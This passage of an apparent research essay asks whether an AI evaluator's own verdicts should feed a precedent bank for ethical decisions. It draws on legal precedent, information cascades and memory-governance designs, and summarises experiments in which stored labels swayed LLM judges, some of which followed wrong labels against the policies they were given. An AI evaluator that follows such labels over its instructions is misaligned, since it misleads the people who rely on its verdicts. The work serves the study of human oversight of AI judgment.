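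### Storing verdicts without showing them

A compromise is to keep every AI verdict and its provenance in an audit log that is excluded from the search for precedents. Reviewers could still search the log, for instance for near-identical requests that received opposite verdicts. This follows Romanchuk and Bondar's proposed rule of labeling what a model generates and excluding it from the observations. Showing the evaluator past AI verdicts marked as such would be a weaker safeguard, because the evaluator would have to discount them by the right amount.

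The log meets the argument from evidence for retrieval, but the verdicts can still affect later evaluators in other ways. The assistant is trained on them, and a future evaluator may be built from that assistant. An operator might also use the log as a test set, which would bring back the problem Dietz describes. To avoid both problems, the operator would have to test the evaluator on fresh human verdicts and not build the next evaluator from a model trained on the old one's decisions.

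Keeping AI verdicts out of the bank only partly answers the argument from authority. Every precedent now has a person's endorsement, but the evaluator still influences the assistant. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* holds that human review and recourse would matter even with reliable AI, because they help show where authority lies and keep decisions open to revision. A log serves these purposes better if the panel can search it and reverse verdicts, although reversing a verdict doesn't undo training that has already used it.

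The compromise gives up most of the coverage and consistency that growing the bank was supposed to provide. The panel can restore some of both. When reviewers find two similar families who received opposite verdicts, panelists can judge the case themselves, and the operator can add it to the bank with their verdict as its label. The panelists need to decide before they see the evaluator's answer. A panelist who approves 50 of the evaluator's verdicts in a few minutes formally endorses them but adds very little evidence of what she would have decided herself.

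## The case for growth under rules of precedent

Courts also decide new cases partly by their own earlier decisions, some of which are wrong. They keep adding to the record but give some decisions more force than others. A trial judge's ruling has less authority than a supreme court's, some appeal rulings bind only the parties to the dispute, and a high court can declare that it made a mistake. An operator who followed this model would add the evaluator's verdicts to the bank but limit how much each could influence later cases. The bank could then cover new situations, such as the AI companion transcripts, while people decided which verdicts counted most.

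### Whose decisions a court must follow

Stare decisis is the legal practice of following earlier decisions. It matters mainly when a judge disagrees with the earlier decision, since a judge who agrees would probably reach the same result without it. As Caputo explains, it works vertically, when a lower court follows a higher one, and horizontally, when a court follows its own past decisions.

Vertical precedent is binding, so a US trial judge must apply a Supreme Court ruling she thinks is wrong. Horizontal precedent is often weaker. The Supreme Court usually follows its own decisions but can overrule them, and federal trial judges can treat one another's decisions as persuasive authority, which a court may consider but need not follow. *Because Someone Said So, That's Why* (2015), an article from the law firm Robins Kaplan, shows judges disagreeing about how much respect such decisions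 deserve. A 1958 ruling said a trial judge should follow a colleague unless the colleague was patently wrong, while a 1977 ruling said nothing compels her to.

In a case bank, the human panel would take the place of the higher court. The evaluator would have to follow a seed case that matched the new one, but it could depart from an AI-labeled case if it gave a reason.

This difference in rank matters because binding precedent affects more than the question it decided. Capps (2026) argues in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* that a judge respects a precedent by treating its conclusion as true for the purposes of her case and then revising her other beliefs to fit. He imagines a trial judge in 1971 who doubts that the US Bill of Rights lets people sue over violations without a statute that says so. But she thinks that if the Fourth Amendment, which covers searches, contains such a right,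 then the Third, which covers the housing of soldiers in private homes, probably does too. She starts with a 10% probability that both amendments contain it, 5% for the Fourth alone, 5% for the Third alone and 80% for neither. The Third Amendment therefore has a 15% chance of containing the right.

The Supreme Court then finds the right in the Fourth Amendment. The judge must drop every possibility in which the Fourth lacks it, which leaves 10% and 5%, and the chance for the Third rises to 10/15, or 67%. Suppose instead that the ruling came from a source that gets such questions right 70% of the time, and that she treated it only as evidence. Bayes' rule would then give

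(0.10 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3) / (0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.3) = 0.085 / 0.36 ≈ 24%.

This second calculation is not in Capps's article. If the ruling was a mistake, treating it as binding spreads the mistake much further into neighboring questions. An operator therefore has good reason to treat the evaluator's own verdicts as persuasive at most.

The operator can set the search software to return AI-labeled cases only when no seed case is close enough to the new one, instead of relying on the evaluator to discount cases marked "persuasive only."

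### Declining to apply a precedent

A judge bound by a precedent can still distinguish it, which means leaving it in force but declining to apply it because the new case differs in a relevant way. The evaluator would do this if it refused a parent with a history of violence toward the child, even though a seed case approved a similar request about a stranger.

Distinguishing a precedent is harder when the precedent was a mistake. Extending it to a similar case repeats the error, but confining it to its own facts treats similar people differently for no good reason. Capps would have the judge ask which outcome she would think correct if the precedent were right, which will sometimes mean extending it and sometimes confining it. Her answer depends on what else she believes, so judges with different outlooks can disagree in good faith about whether a precedent applies. Runs of the same evaluator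 have much the same outlook, so they are likely to miss the same differences between cases.

*The Path Dependence of the Law* suggests that precedent also discourages judges from detecting changed conditions, because they have less need to justify a decision when they see nothing new in the case. An operator could counter this by making the evaluator name the most important difference between the new case and each precedent, even when it follows the precedent. This would give reviewers something to check, but a fluent model can always name some difference. Caputo discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are similar and different in endless ways, so analogies need some theory of which differences matter. In cases about parents and teenagers, the panel would have to supply much of that theory.

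### Admitting that a decision was wrong

A court with the authority can overrule a wrong precedent. The US Supreme Court has explained its reasons for overruling at length in its abortion cases. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) recognized a constitutional right to abortion. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) kept the core of that decision, and *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) overruled both. In the two later cases, the Court used overlapping but different lists of considerations, most of which have a rough counterpart in a case bank.

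| Consideration | *Casey* (1992) | *Dobbs* (2022) | Counterpart in a case bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the earlier decision | Not enough without some further reason | The nature of the error comes first | The panel would have decided the case differently |
| Quality of the reasoning | Not a separate factor | Listed | The stored reasons rely on something irrelevant, such as who pays the phone bill |
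| Whether courts can apply the rule in practice | Listed | Listed | Repeated runs of the evaluator apply the precedent inconsistently |
| Reliance on the rule | Listed and read broadly | Listed, but only concrete reliance counts | People have made plans around how the assistant behaves |
| Fit with other law | Has later law left the rule behind? | Has the rule distorted other areas of law? | Newer human verdicts on nearby cases point the other way |
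| Changed facts | Listed | Not a separate factor | A practice such as location sharing has become normal |

The main disagreement is about whether error alone is enough to overrule a precedent. In *Casey*, the Court called for a special reason beyond the belief that the earlier case was wrong. The *Dobbs* majority gave the error itself more weight and, in a passage Caputo quotes, called adherence to precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command." The dissenting justices said the majority had abandoned a principle central to the rule of law.

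*Casey*'s caution about overruling precedent makes sense where people have arranged their lives around a decision. Parents never see the evaluator's verdicts, so few can have relied on any particular one. The assistant's training depends on those verdicts, which is a reason to correct a bad one quickly. An operator could therefore let the panel overrule an AI-labeled case simply because it was wrong. The operator could require a further reason for overruling a seed case, because each new group of panelists might otherwise replace the last group's standards with its own. The evaluator should not be able to overrule a seed case at all, just as a trial judge cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

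Overruling a case also raises the practical problem of what to do about the stored cases that the evaluator decided after consulting it.

### Decisions that carry little weight alone

US federal appeals courts designate most of their opinions non-precedential. Such an opinion settles the dispute between the parties but does not bind judges in later cases, so courts can handle routine appeals without turning every one into a rule.

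An operator could give AI verdicts the same status by default. The operator would still use the verdict on the mother's request to reward or penalize the assistant, but would keep it in the audit log rather than the bank. The panel could later promote it to the bank if it answered a question that no seed case covered and panelists who judged the facts for themselves reached the same verdict. Promotion would serve as an admission gate, a test that a verdict must pass before it enters the bank.

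Courts do not always distinguish sharply between published and unpublished opinions. Robins Kaplan reported in 2015 that courts were placing less emphasis on whether an appeal opinion had been published. Software can enforce the distinction more strictly, because the evaluator cannot read a case that its search never returns.

Another approach, called jurisprudence constante, gives weight to a series of decisions and very little to any one of them. It comes from civil law systems, where codes rather than court decisions are the main source of law. Caputo suggests in a footnote that it might be worth exploring for AI. He cites Robert Henry, who argued in 1929 that it might be a better form of precedent than stare decisis.

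A precedent bank might require ten AI verdicts on the same question to agree before any of them can guide later verdicts. This would stop an occasional odd verdict from influencing later ones. Suppose again that the evaluator approves a borderline request 60% of the time. The chance that ten separate runs all agree is 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so an unsettled question would rarely look settled. The calculation assumes that no run sees another's verdict. If each run reads the earlier verdicts, all ten can agree because the first happened to be an approval.

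### How courts get stuck

Courts have the same problem, even with all these devices. Hathaway (2001), in *Path Dependence in the Law*, describes three ways early decisions shape later law. Each decision makes a similar one more likely. The law can change in bursts, but only by modifying existing law. And the order in which courts consider competing options can affect which one wins. Hathaway concludes that courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where these effects are especially harmful. That advice suits a bank on a new subject, where the first few verdicts might otherwise settle the question for all later users.

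Bell notes in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that law does break away from its past despite path dependence, but that the room for change depends heavily on how many other parts of the law rely on the existing approach. A legal rule usually takes years to become so embedded, but a bank that adds 50 verdicts a day could hold hundreds that rely on a bad precedent before the panel had looked at it.

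Economists have a more exact model of how a group gets stuck. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews work on people who face the same decision one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. In a cascade, the earlier choices outweigh each newcomer's own evidence, so everyone makes the same choice whatever their evidence suggests.

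Suppose several judges answer the same question in turn, each choosing to approve or refuse. Both answers are equally likely to be correct at the start, and each judge's own reading of the facts is right 70% of the time.

1. Ann's reading favors approval, so she approves.
2. Bob can tell from this what Ann's reading was. If his own also favors approval, he approves. If it favors refusal, the two readings cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he approves.
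3. Carol's reading favors refusal. The two approvals alone make approval about 75% likely to be correct, and her own contrary reading lowers this only to about 57%. She therefore approves.
4. Dan knows that Carol would have approved whatever her reading was, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the position she was in, and he approves too, as does everyone after him.

The first two judges start a correct cascade with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise their decisions cancel out and the next two judges start afresh. In the long run, the wrong answer wins with probability 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%, slightly better than the 30% error rate of a judge working alone. But if 25 judges voted without seeing one another's decisions, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Together, the judges' readings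 contain nearly enough evidence to settle the question, but most of that evidence never enters the record when judges follow precedent.

These cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasize. If one person refused after judging the case without seeing the earlier decisions, and the next judge knew this, she would again follow her own reading of the case. But to do so, she would also have to know that the long run of approvals contained only about two judges' worth of evidence. If an evaluator treats a thousand approvals as a thousand separate pieces of evidence, one refusal by a panelist will hardly affect it.

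Real courts may avoid some of this because judges publish reasons as well as outcomes. Talley argued in *Precedential Cascades* that cascades among courts require quite restrictive conditions, partly because a written opinion can convey detail that the outcome alone does not. Busy judges may still give more weight to the outcome than to the detail. Wrong cascades can also last in law because the Supreme Court rarely reviews a question on which the lower courts agree. Similarly, an operator who sent the panel only those cases where the evaluator's verdicts conflicted would miss errors that the evaluator made consistently.

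As a simple precaution based on the model, the evaluator could judge each case before seeing any precedents, and the operator could store that first verdict beside the final one. Reviewers would then see when a long line of approvals included many cases that the evaluator had first refused.

### What courts have that one evaluator lacks

The comparison with courts assumes that someone will challenge a bad precedent. In a lawsuit, each side has a reason to look for facts the other left out and precedents the other would rather ignore. But the evaluator reads only the mother's account of her son, and nobody argues for him or mentions that he asked her last month to stay out of his messages.

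The losing side in court can often appeal to different judges. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that the usual methods for training AI models on written principles have no equivalent review of how a model interprets those principles. Other judges, scholars and the public can also criticize court opinions. An AI evaluator can write reasons too, but outsiders will see them only if the operator publishes them, and the reasons may not describe what produced the verdict.

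Judges also differ. One may reject a bad argument that another accepted, and a court in another place may try a different rule. *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* argues that the common law tended to produce efficient rules partly because precedent was weak and authority was spread across several centers. This argument is historical and concerns efficiency rather than moral questions, but both conditions would plausibly help a legal system correct its mistakes. A bank of precedents filled by one model has a single center of authority, and its precedents may not be weak in practice.

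An operator can build substitutes for some of these features. One run of a model could argue for the parent and another for the teenager, and the panel could hear appeals from reviewers who object to a verdict. The substitutes are weaker if the same model plays every part. If the model overlooks the privacy interest of the teenager's friend, its argument for the teenager is likely to omit it too.

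These differences affect how much weight a settled line of verdicts deserves. Suppose the evaluator has a usual answer to each kind of question, which is correct on 70% of questions, and any single run gives that answer 90% of the time. One verdict is then correct with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. If five separate runs agree, the probability rises to 70%, and further agreement can't raise it above that. Five independent judges who were each right 70% of the time would be right almost 99% of the time when they all agreed.

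A consistent line of verdicts from one model therefore deserves only slightly more weight than a single verdict. Even that small gain could disappear if later runs read the earlier verdicts. An operator who adopted jurisprudence constante should count only verdicts that the evaluator reached without seeing any AI-labeled cases, which each case's provenance would show.

Agreement between several different models could count for more, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. A line of precedent could also count for more if panelists judged a random sample of its cases without seeing the verdicts and mostly agreed with them. But most of the support would then come from the panel's agreement, which the operator could get for a line of any length.

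### What AI researchers have borrowed so far

Caputo goes furthest in applying legal theory to AI, but his essay offers only proposals, and he says that experiments are needed to find out which would work. He suggests that members of the public decide how AI systems should act in particular cases, and that their decisions then serve as fixed points for later ones. He also wants higher-level oversight of how a model extends its cases. He compares this to the US Congress, which can pass a law to reverse a court's reading of a statute and so tell the courts that they extended their precedents the wrong way. In a case bank, the panel could likewise write a general instruction when it found a group of bad verdicts, instead of overruling them one at a time.

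He and colleagues ran experiments on the interpretation of written rules. They describe stare decisis as one way courts limit a judge's discretion, but do not test a version of it. Five open models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

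The researchers then told every model to interpret the five most disputed rules in the same way, for example narrowly or broadly. They tried 12 such instructions, all based on methods courts use to read statutes. Disagreement was generally at or near its highest when the models had no instruction, although the benefit of instructions varied by rule and some helped little.

Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which here is 0 when all judgments agree and 1 when they split evenly. One rule originally told a model to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. After the researchers revised it to tell the model not to promote or condone them, average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who checked the change saw no substantial shift in meaning, but a response that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the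 new rule and only arguably satisfies the old one. The judgments in this test came from a single model using 12 methods of interpretation. The researchers acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's writers intended.

They treat disagreement mainly as noise to reduce. It is also useful information for a growing bank of precedents, since a question on which five models disagree is a poor candidate for a precedent. If the operator told all five models to read the rule narrowly, they might agree more often, but the moral question would be no more settled.

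*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of controls called SSGM, for Stability and Safety-Governed Memory. The controls draw on neuroscience and on older software for keeping databases consistent, not on law, but several resemble legal ones. A gate rejects any new memory that contradicts a protected set of core facts, much as a lower court may not contradict a higher one. Each memory carries proof of its source. The system also keeps a permanent log of its original observations, which it uses from time to time to correct a working memory that it can revise.

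There is a short proof that regular corrections limit drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T updates can reach T × ε. If the system corrects itself every N updates, the total error stays near N × ε or below, however long it runs. With 50 verdicts a day, each counted as one update, a weekly correction would limit the error to about 350ε, compared with 1,500ε after 30 days without correction.

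The proof assumes that each correction leaves only a small error. That is reasonable when an agent has misremembered something in its log. In one example, "I like mild spicy food" gradually becomes "loves very spicy food," but the log still has the original words. A log of the mother's request can restore what she wrote, but it can't show what the panel would have decided unless the panel had judged her case. Correcting ethical verdicts would require fresh human judgments, so the work would grow with the number of verdicts that people had to check.

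The gate has the same weakness as Canavotto and Horty's formal model of precedent, because both check only for contradictions. If no seed case concerns parents who are merely curious, a verdict approving their requests passes the gate.

SSGM also lets old memories fade. It scores each memory by w = exp(−(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the system last successfully used the memory, and η and κ set the speed and shape of the decline. A memory whose score falls too low drops out of the search. This is a sensible way to remove unused details, but it would work badly for precedents, because a wrong verdict on a common kind of request would be used every few days, which would reset t each time, while a correct verdict on a rare kind of request would fade.

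Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a design and leave its predictions for others to test. They warn that a strict gate can stop a system from learning about real changes, such as a user's new address. In a case bank, the seed cases would be the protected core. If most families came to accept location sharing, the gate would keep rejecting verdicts that reflected the new view until the panel overruled the old seed cases.

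## Does a stored verdict pull the next one?

Rules about which verdicts may enter a bank matter only if stored labels change the evaluator's decisions. If the evaluator read the facts of each precedent but ignored its label, a wrong stored verdict would do no more harm than a right one.

Early experiments gave some reason to expect that a stored verdict would have little effect on the next one. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that when language models saw a few labeled examples before each new item, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance only slightly. The models seemed to have already learned to connect, say, a favorable review with the word "positive," and they seemed to take little more from the examples than the format and the range of possible answers.

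*Z-ICL* (2022) reports an exception in which models tended to copy an example's label, correct or not, when the example closely resembled the new item. This matters for a case bank because it searches for such examples. Newer models differ in how readily they copy. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and a rule drawn from the whole prompt gave another. About a third tended to give the copied answer, a few showed no clear tendency, and the rest followed the rule.

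### Changing three labels and nothing else

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how labels affect decisions about refunds, warranties and insurance claims. One of the researchers paraphrased nine public policies, such as Steam's refund rules and Apple's limited warranty, and wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the study's main model, decided each request four times without precedents. The test cases were the 65 requests it approved between 25% and 75% of the time.

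The same researcher then wrote six near-copies of each request by changing one to five details. By the researcher's reading of the policy, three deserved approval and three deserved denial. The model saw the policy, the request and one of these sets of three as precedents, either all marked APPROVE, all marked DENY, or shown without decisions. Its instructions were to apply the written criteria to the facts, so the labels had no official authority. A second group of 34 requests fell under the policies of six fictional organizations, so no model could have seen those policies in training.

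In one case, a customer asked Steam to refund a cooperative game bought nine days earlier, because an update had removed the cooperative mode. The customer had played for three hours, and Steam's policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play, leaving other requests to Steam's discretion. The three precedents were similar complaints, each with a fact that counted against it: one concerned in-game currency, one came from a player banned for cheating, and one arrived 200 days after the purchase. When the precedents were marked DENY, DeepSeek approved the customer's request in none of six tries. When they were marked APPROVE, it approved the request all six times, once citing "similar past cases" in its explanation. The policy ruled out refunds for the currency and the banned player, so the model was following labels even though two of them contradicted the policy it had been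 given.

The label effect is the approval rate with APPROVE labels minus the rate with DENY labels, averaged over the two sets of precedents. It was large for all three models.

| Model | Policies | Label effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Nine public | 41.7 | 31.3 to 52.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Nine public | 32.7 | 22.2 to 41.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Six fictional | 53.7 | 40.7 to 66.7 |
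| GPT-5.6 Luna | Six fictional | 31.2 | 18.4 to 44.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Six fictional | 30.9 | 16.9 to 45.7 |

Whether the precedents arrived as a user's message, one of the model's own turns or a search result made no detectable difference. Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered lowered the effect on the fictional policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points. But reasoning also cut its approval rate without precedents from 54.4% to 25.0%, which may account for part of the drop in the effect.

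### The facts push the other way

The facts of the precedents had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the labels, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often beside precedents that deserved approval than beside precedents that deserved denial (interval 12.8 to 40.0). For Luna the difference was 21.0 points (9.5 to 35.4). DeepSeek's approval rates on the public policies show both effects:

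| Labels on the precedents | Precedents that deserved approval (%) | Precedents that deserved denial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| DENY | 5.6 | 28.7 |

Without any precedents, the rate was 55.1%.

One explanation is that the model infers from the stronger cases what the new request lacks. In the approvable near-copies of the Steam case, the customers had all played for less than two hours, so three hours stands out as a defect. The other explanation is a contrast bias, in which the model judges a case more harshly after seeing good ones, as a teacher who has just read three excellent essays may find a decent one poor.

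If the push only corrected the model's mistakes, it should appear mainly on requests that people would deny. Three annotators judged 40 of the requests using the written policies, without seeing any precedents. The push was 24.6 points on the requests they would approve and 23.3 on those they would deny, so it moved decisions away from the human answer about as strongly as toward it. This doesn't rule out the first explanation, because a model might treat anything missing from a request as a reason to deny it, even something the policy doesn't require.

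Approvable precedents that rely on an unrelated rule could distinguish the two explanations. They don't reveal anything missing from the new request, so they should lower approval only if the model has a contrast bias. Yao and colleagues came close to testing this when they paired each request with the near-copies of another request, but in 52 of the 65 cases the two requests relied on the same rules.

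Under either explanation, wrong labels shift approval more than right ones. In the table, correctly labeled precedents move approval from 28.7% to 44.1%, a difference of 15.4 points, because the effects of the label and the facts partly cancel out. With wrong labels, the two effects reinforce each other, and approval goes from 5.6% to 73.6%, a difference of 68 points. (These differences are calculated from the averages, and the study gives no intervals for them.) In the invented bank, a mistaken approval for merely curious parents would help a father with a vague worry, both because its label favors approval and because his reasons look better beside theirs.

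However, the wrong labels in the experiment contradicted fairly clear facts. An evaluator's real mistakes will more often be in close calls, where the facts don't clearly favor either verdict and should influence the evaluator less.

The same pattern could slow drift. As the approvals in a bank move from the worried mother toward the merely curious parents, each new request is a little weaker than the last one approved. DeepSeek approved requests less often when they appeared beside stronger, correctly approved near-copies (44.1%) than when it saw no precedents (55.1%). If moral cases work the same way, the contrast with stronger precedents would make the next weak request less likely to be approved, until the bank contained a mistaken approval of an even weaker one.

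### Why a denser bank has more influence

The label effect depends heavily on how closely the precedents match the request. Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek near-copies of either the request itself or another request under the same policy. The label effect was 42.7 points with the request's own near-copies and 9.0 with the other's, though the interval for the second figure ran from 0.0 to 16.5. The effect of the facts changed much less, from 29.0 to 22.3 points. The two sets also differed in the rules they relied on, so similarity may not explain the whole gap. On the fictional policies, where the unrelated precedents were clear cases, their labels still moved approval by 15 to 23 points.

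As the bank grows, a new request is more likely to have a near-copy in it. If each stored case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a near-copy, the chance that a bank of n cases contains at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 18% for the 200 seed cases and 82% for the 1,700 cases in the bank after 30 days. The chance of three or more, the number Yao and colleagues used, rises from about 0.1% to 24%. By then 88% of the cases are AI-labeled, so most near-copies will have the evaluator's own labels. The evaluator's share of near-copies may be even higher than 88%, because new requests probably resemble last week's requests more than they resemble seed cases that people chose in advance.

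Some kinds of request also recur more often than others. The mother's situation may come up every few days and the AI companion transcripts once a month, so the evaluator's own labels would gain influence first on the most common kinds of request.

A simple search is enough to find near-copies once they are in the store. For a separate test of re-checking stored labels, Yao and colleagues filled a store with 468 cases, including many near-copies of the test requests. Ordinary keyword matching returned near-copies in 96 of 102 places. Because they had added the near-copies deliberately, this figure doesn't show how common near-copies are in a real bank.

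This complicates the argument for growing the bank, because the close precedents that supporters of growth want are also the ones whose labels most influence new verdicts. That influence helps when the labels are right, as Chen and Zhang found with human labels. But a denser bank gives wrong labels more influence too, so label quality matters more as the bank grows.

Labels may have less influence on clear cases. DeepSeek also decided 72 requests from outside the selected group, most of which it had always approved or always denied in earlier tries. Labels moved approval by only 4.0 points (0.3 to 7.8), which narrowly missed the standard the researchers had set in advance. But the only precedents for each of these requests were near-copies of a different request, which weakens the label effect even on close calls.

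Without precedents, Luna decided 45 of the 65 public-policy requests the same way in all six tries. The labels on near-copies still moved its approval rate on those requests by 27.2 points (17.4 to 37.0), so an operator can't assume that a consistent evaluator will resist a bad precedent.

One test used questions with calculable answers, such as whether a return met a 14-day deadline. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without precedents, 93.8% with correctly labeled precedents and 81.2% with wrongly labeled ones. The test was inconclusive because the interval for the difference between correct and wrong labels included zero.

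None of these experiments used a live stream of cases in which the model's own verdicts became its next precedents. The researchers chose the precedents or built the store, and in the main experiments all three labels agreed. The experiments show that a stored label can strongly influence a new decision, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a working store with one near-copy among several looser matches.

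### Earlier judgments in the same conversation

An evaluator can also see its earlier verdicts without searching a bank if the operator runs many cases through one conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model judged an item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, which were mostly "yes," mostly "no" or evenly split. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's usual answer differed from its answer alone. Some of those changes would have happened by chance. The shift was about twice as large on items where the model had been unsure, and overall it was no larger after 50 judgments than after 5.

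The direction of the shift is less certain. Temkit describes verdicts as moving toward the majority of the earlier answers, but the paper's own formula implies this only when those answers were mostly "yes". After a mostly "yes" history, "yes" became about 5 points more common. After a mostly "no" history, the average score is −0.113, which means "no" became about 11 points less common. The most extreme examples fit the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano always rejected five rude or inflammatory comments when it saw them alone, but always accepted them after a run of mostly "no" answers.

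If the formula is right, a history of refusals made approval more likely, which looks more like a contrast with the earlier items than a tendency to repeat their labels. Temkit's earlier answers were all accurate, so a history full of refusals was also full of bad items. The experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier judgments disturb later ones, especially on close calls, but weak evidence that a verdict makes the same verdict more likely next time. Yao and colleagues ran a small test of the same kind. DeepSeek approved requests 9.4 points less often after deciding three clearly approvable cases than after three clearly deniable ones, but the interval for the difference (−26.8 to 5.4) included zero.

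Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied the extreme case of a near-copy, where the earlier verdict is about the same item. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version, a note called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.71 on average, and it passed the texts 22 percentage points less often. The design can't separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the note, or show whether a high score would raise grades.

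The researchers also used 441 commercial messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when the note included the wrong label. The researchers supplied a false label for the other 219 messages. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without the note, and it switched to the false label on 17 of those 167, or about 10%.

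A warning to disregard the note prevented any detectable loss of accuracy on these 219 messages. The researchers tried the same warning with numerical grades on only one text. The grades still shifted, and asking for step-by-step analysis made the shift larger. An operator who wants the evaluator to reconsider a stored verdict would do better to hide the old label than to ask the evaluator to ignore it.

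### What a test on moral cases would have to measure

The policies in these experiments at least define what counts. There may be no rule that settles a parent's request to read a teenager's messages, so a precedent could have more influence there. The nearest evidence is from *Judge AI*, in which Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Prompting GPT-4o to behave more like the judges didn't work. But legal precedent has an authority that AI verdicts lack, so a model that follows it may be doing what the law requires.

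A test of whether stored moral verdicts pull later ones would first have to measure how much verdicts vary without precedents. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports that 37.9% of dilemmas kept their verdicts through superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. Verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, and a model was more likely to flip on a dilemma if its verdicts there were already inconsistent. If an evaluator approves a request in 12 of 20 runs without precedents, approving it in 13 of 20 with them is no evidence of a pull.

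The test would also need to separate the effect of the label from that of the story around it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that emotional text with no moral bearing on a case can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%. A precedent about a frightened mother could therefore influence a verdict through its emotional content, whatever its label. Comparing the same precedent with opposite labels would cancel that influence, but comparing results with and without the precedent would not. The researchers would therefore need versions with the labels removed, and others with neutral text of similar length.

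A precedent test should also control for order, with each case appearing first, in the middle and last equally often. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents each pair of wrongs in both orders, since models tend to favor an option because of its position. It notes that order also affects people's moral judgments, and that nobody has settled whether models are more sensitive to order than people are.

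Similar wording is a poor guide to moral similarity, so a moral test would need some precedents that are close in wording but morally different, and others that describe different events but raise the same moral issue. If labels influence new verdicts mainly through similar wording, the evaluator will extend the approval it gave the mother to a father with a history of violence.

The most important measurement is whether the pull brings verdicts closer to people's judgments or takes them further away. Yao and colleagues could ask three annotators for a consensus answer, but a panel may split on a moral case, and the split is then part of the standard. Let h be the share of the panel that would approve, a₀ the evaluator's approval rate without precedents and a₁ its rate with a labeled one. The change in distance is

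|a₁ − h| − |a₀ − h|,

which is positive when the precedent moves the evaluator away from the panel. Suppose the panel splits 4 to 3 for approval (h ≈ 0.57), the evaluator approves 60% of the time alone, and an APPROVE label raises that to 95%. The majority view hasn't changed, and an accuracy score based on it would improve. By this measure, the evaluator has moved 35 points further from the panel, because the label made a contested question look settled.

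Some runs should mark each label as a panel's decision or an AI's, to test whether the evaluator weighs them differently. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's agreement with a text fell from 95% to 15% when the researchers attributed the text to a different source, so the marking could have a large effect.

To measure the pull in a working bank, researchers could start two copies that differ in one label, such as the verdict on the mother's request. They would send the same month of requests through both, store each evaluator's verdicts in its own copy as they came in, and count how many later verdicts differed. Random variation would produce some differences, so they would also need to run pairs of identical copies for comparison. Any extra differences between the copies that started with different labels would come from that one label, whether it affected a later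 verdict directly or through a chain of other cases.

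## Do errors compound, level off or take over?

A wrong precedent can make the next verdict more likely to be wrong. Over thousands of verdicts, the share of wrong precedents in a bank of precedents could level off, or it could climb until nearly all of them are wrong. Two studies from 2026 modeled loops of this kind and ran them with language models. The wrong share leveled off in one study, while most runs in the other ended either nearly free of errors or nearly all wrong. Research on AI models that train on AI-generated data suggests that keeping the original human data can limit the damage. All of this work used questions with a correct answer, so its relevance to ethical verdicts depends on how similar the mechanisms are.

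### A loop that levels off

In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that turns questions into database queries. For each question, the agent looks up the four most similar past attempts in its memory and writes a query. It then judges whether its answer is right, without seeing the correct one, and stores the attempt with that judgment. It never deletes stored attempts. The agent trusts the attempts it has judged right, and the wrong share here is the fraction of those that are wrong.

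The model of this loop has four quantities:

- e₀ is the agent's error rate when its precedents are all clean.
- κ (kappa) is how much the error rate rises as the precedents go from all clean to all wrong.
- ℓ is the chance that the agent accepts a wrong answer as right.
- s is the chance that it accepts a right answer as right.

If a share p of the trusted attempts are wrong, the error rate on new questions is

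e(p) = e₀ + κp,

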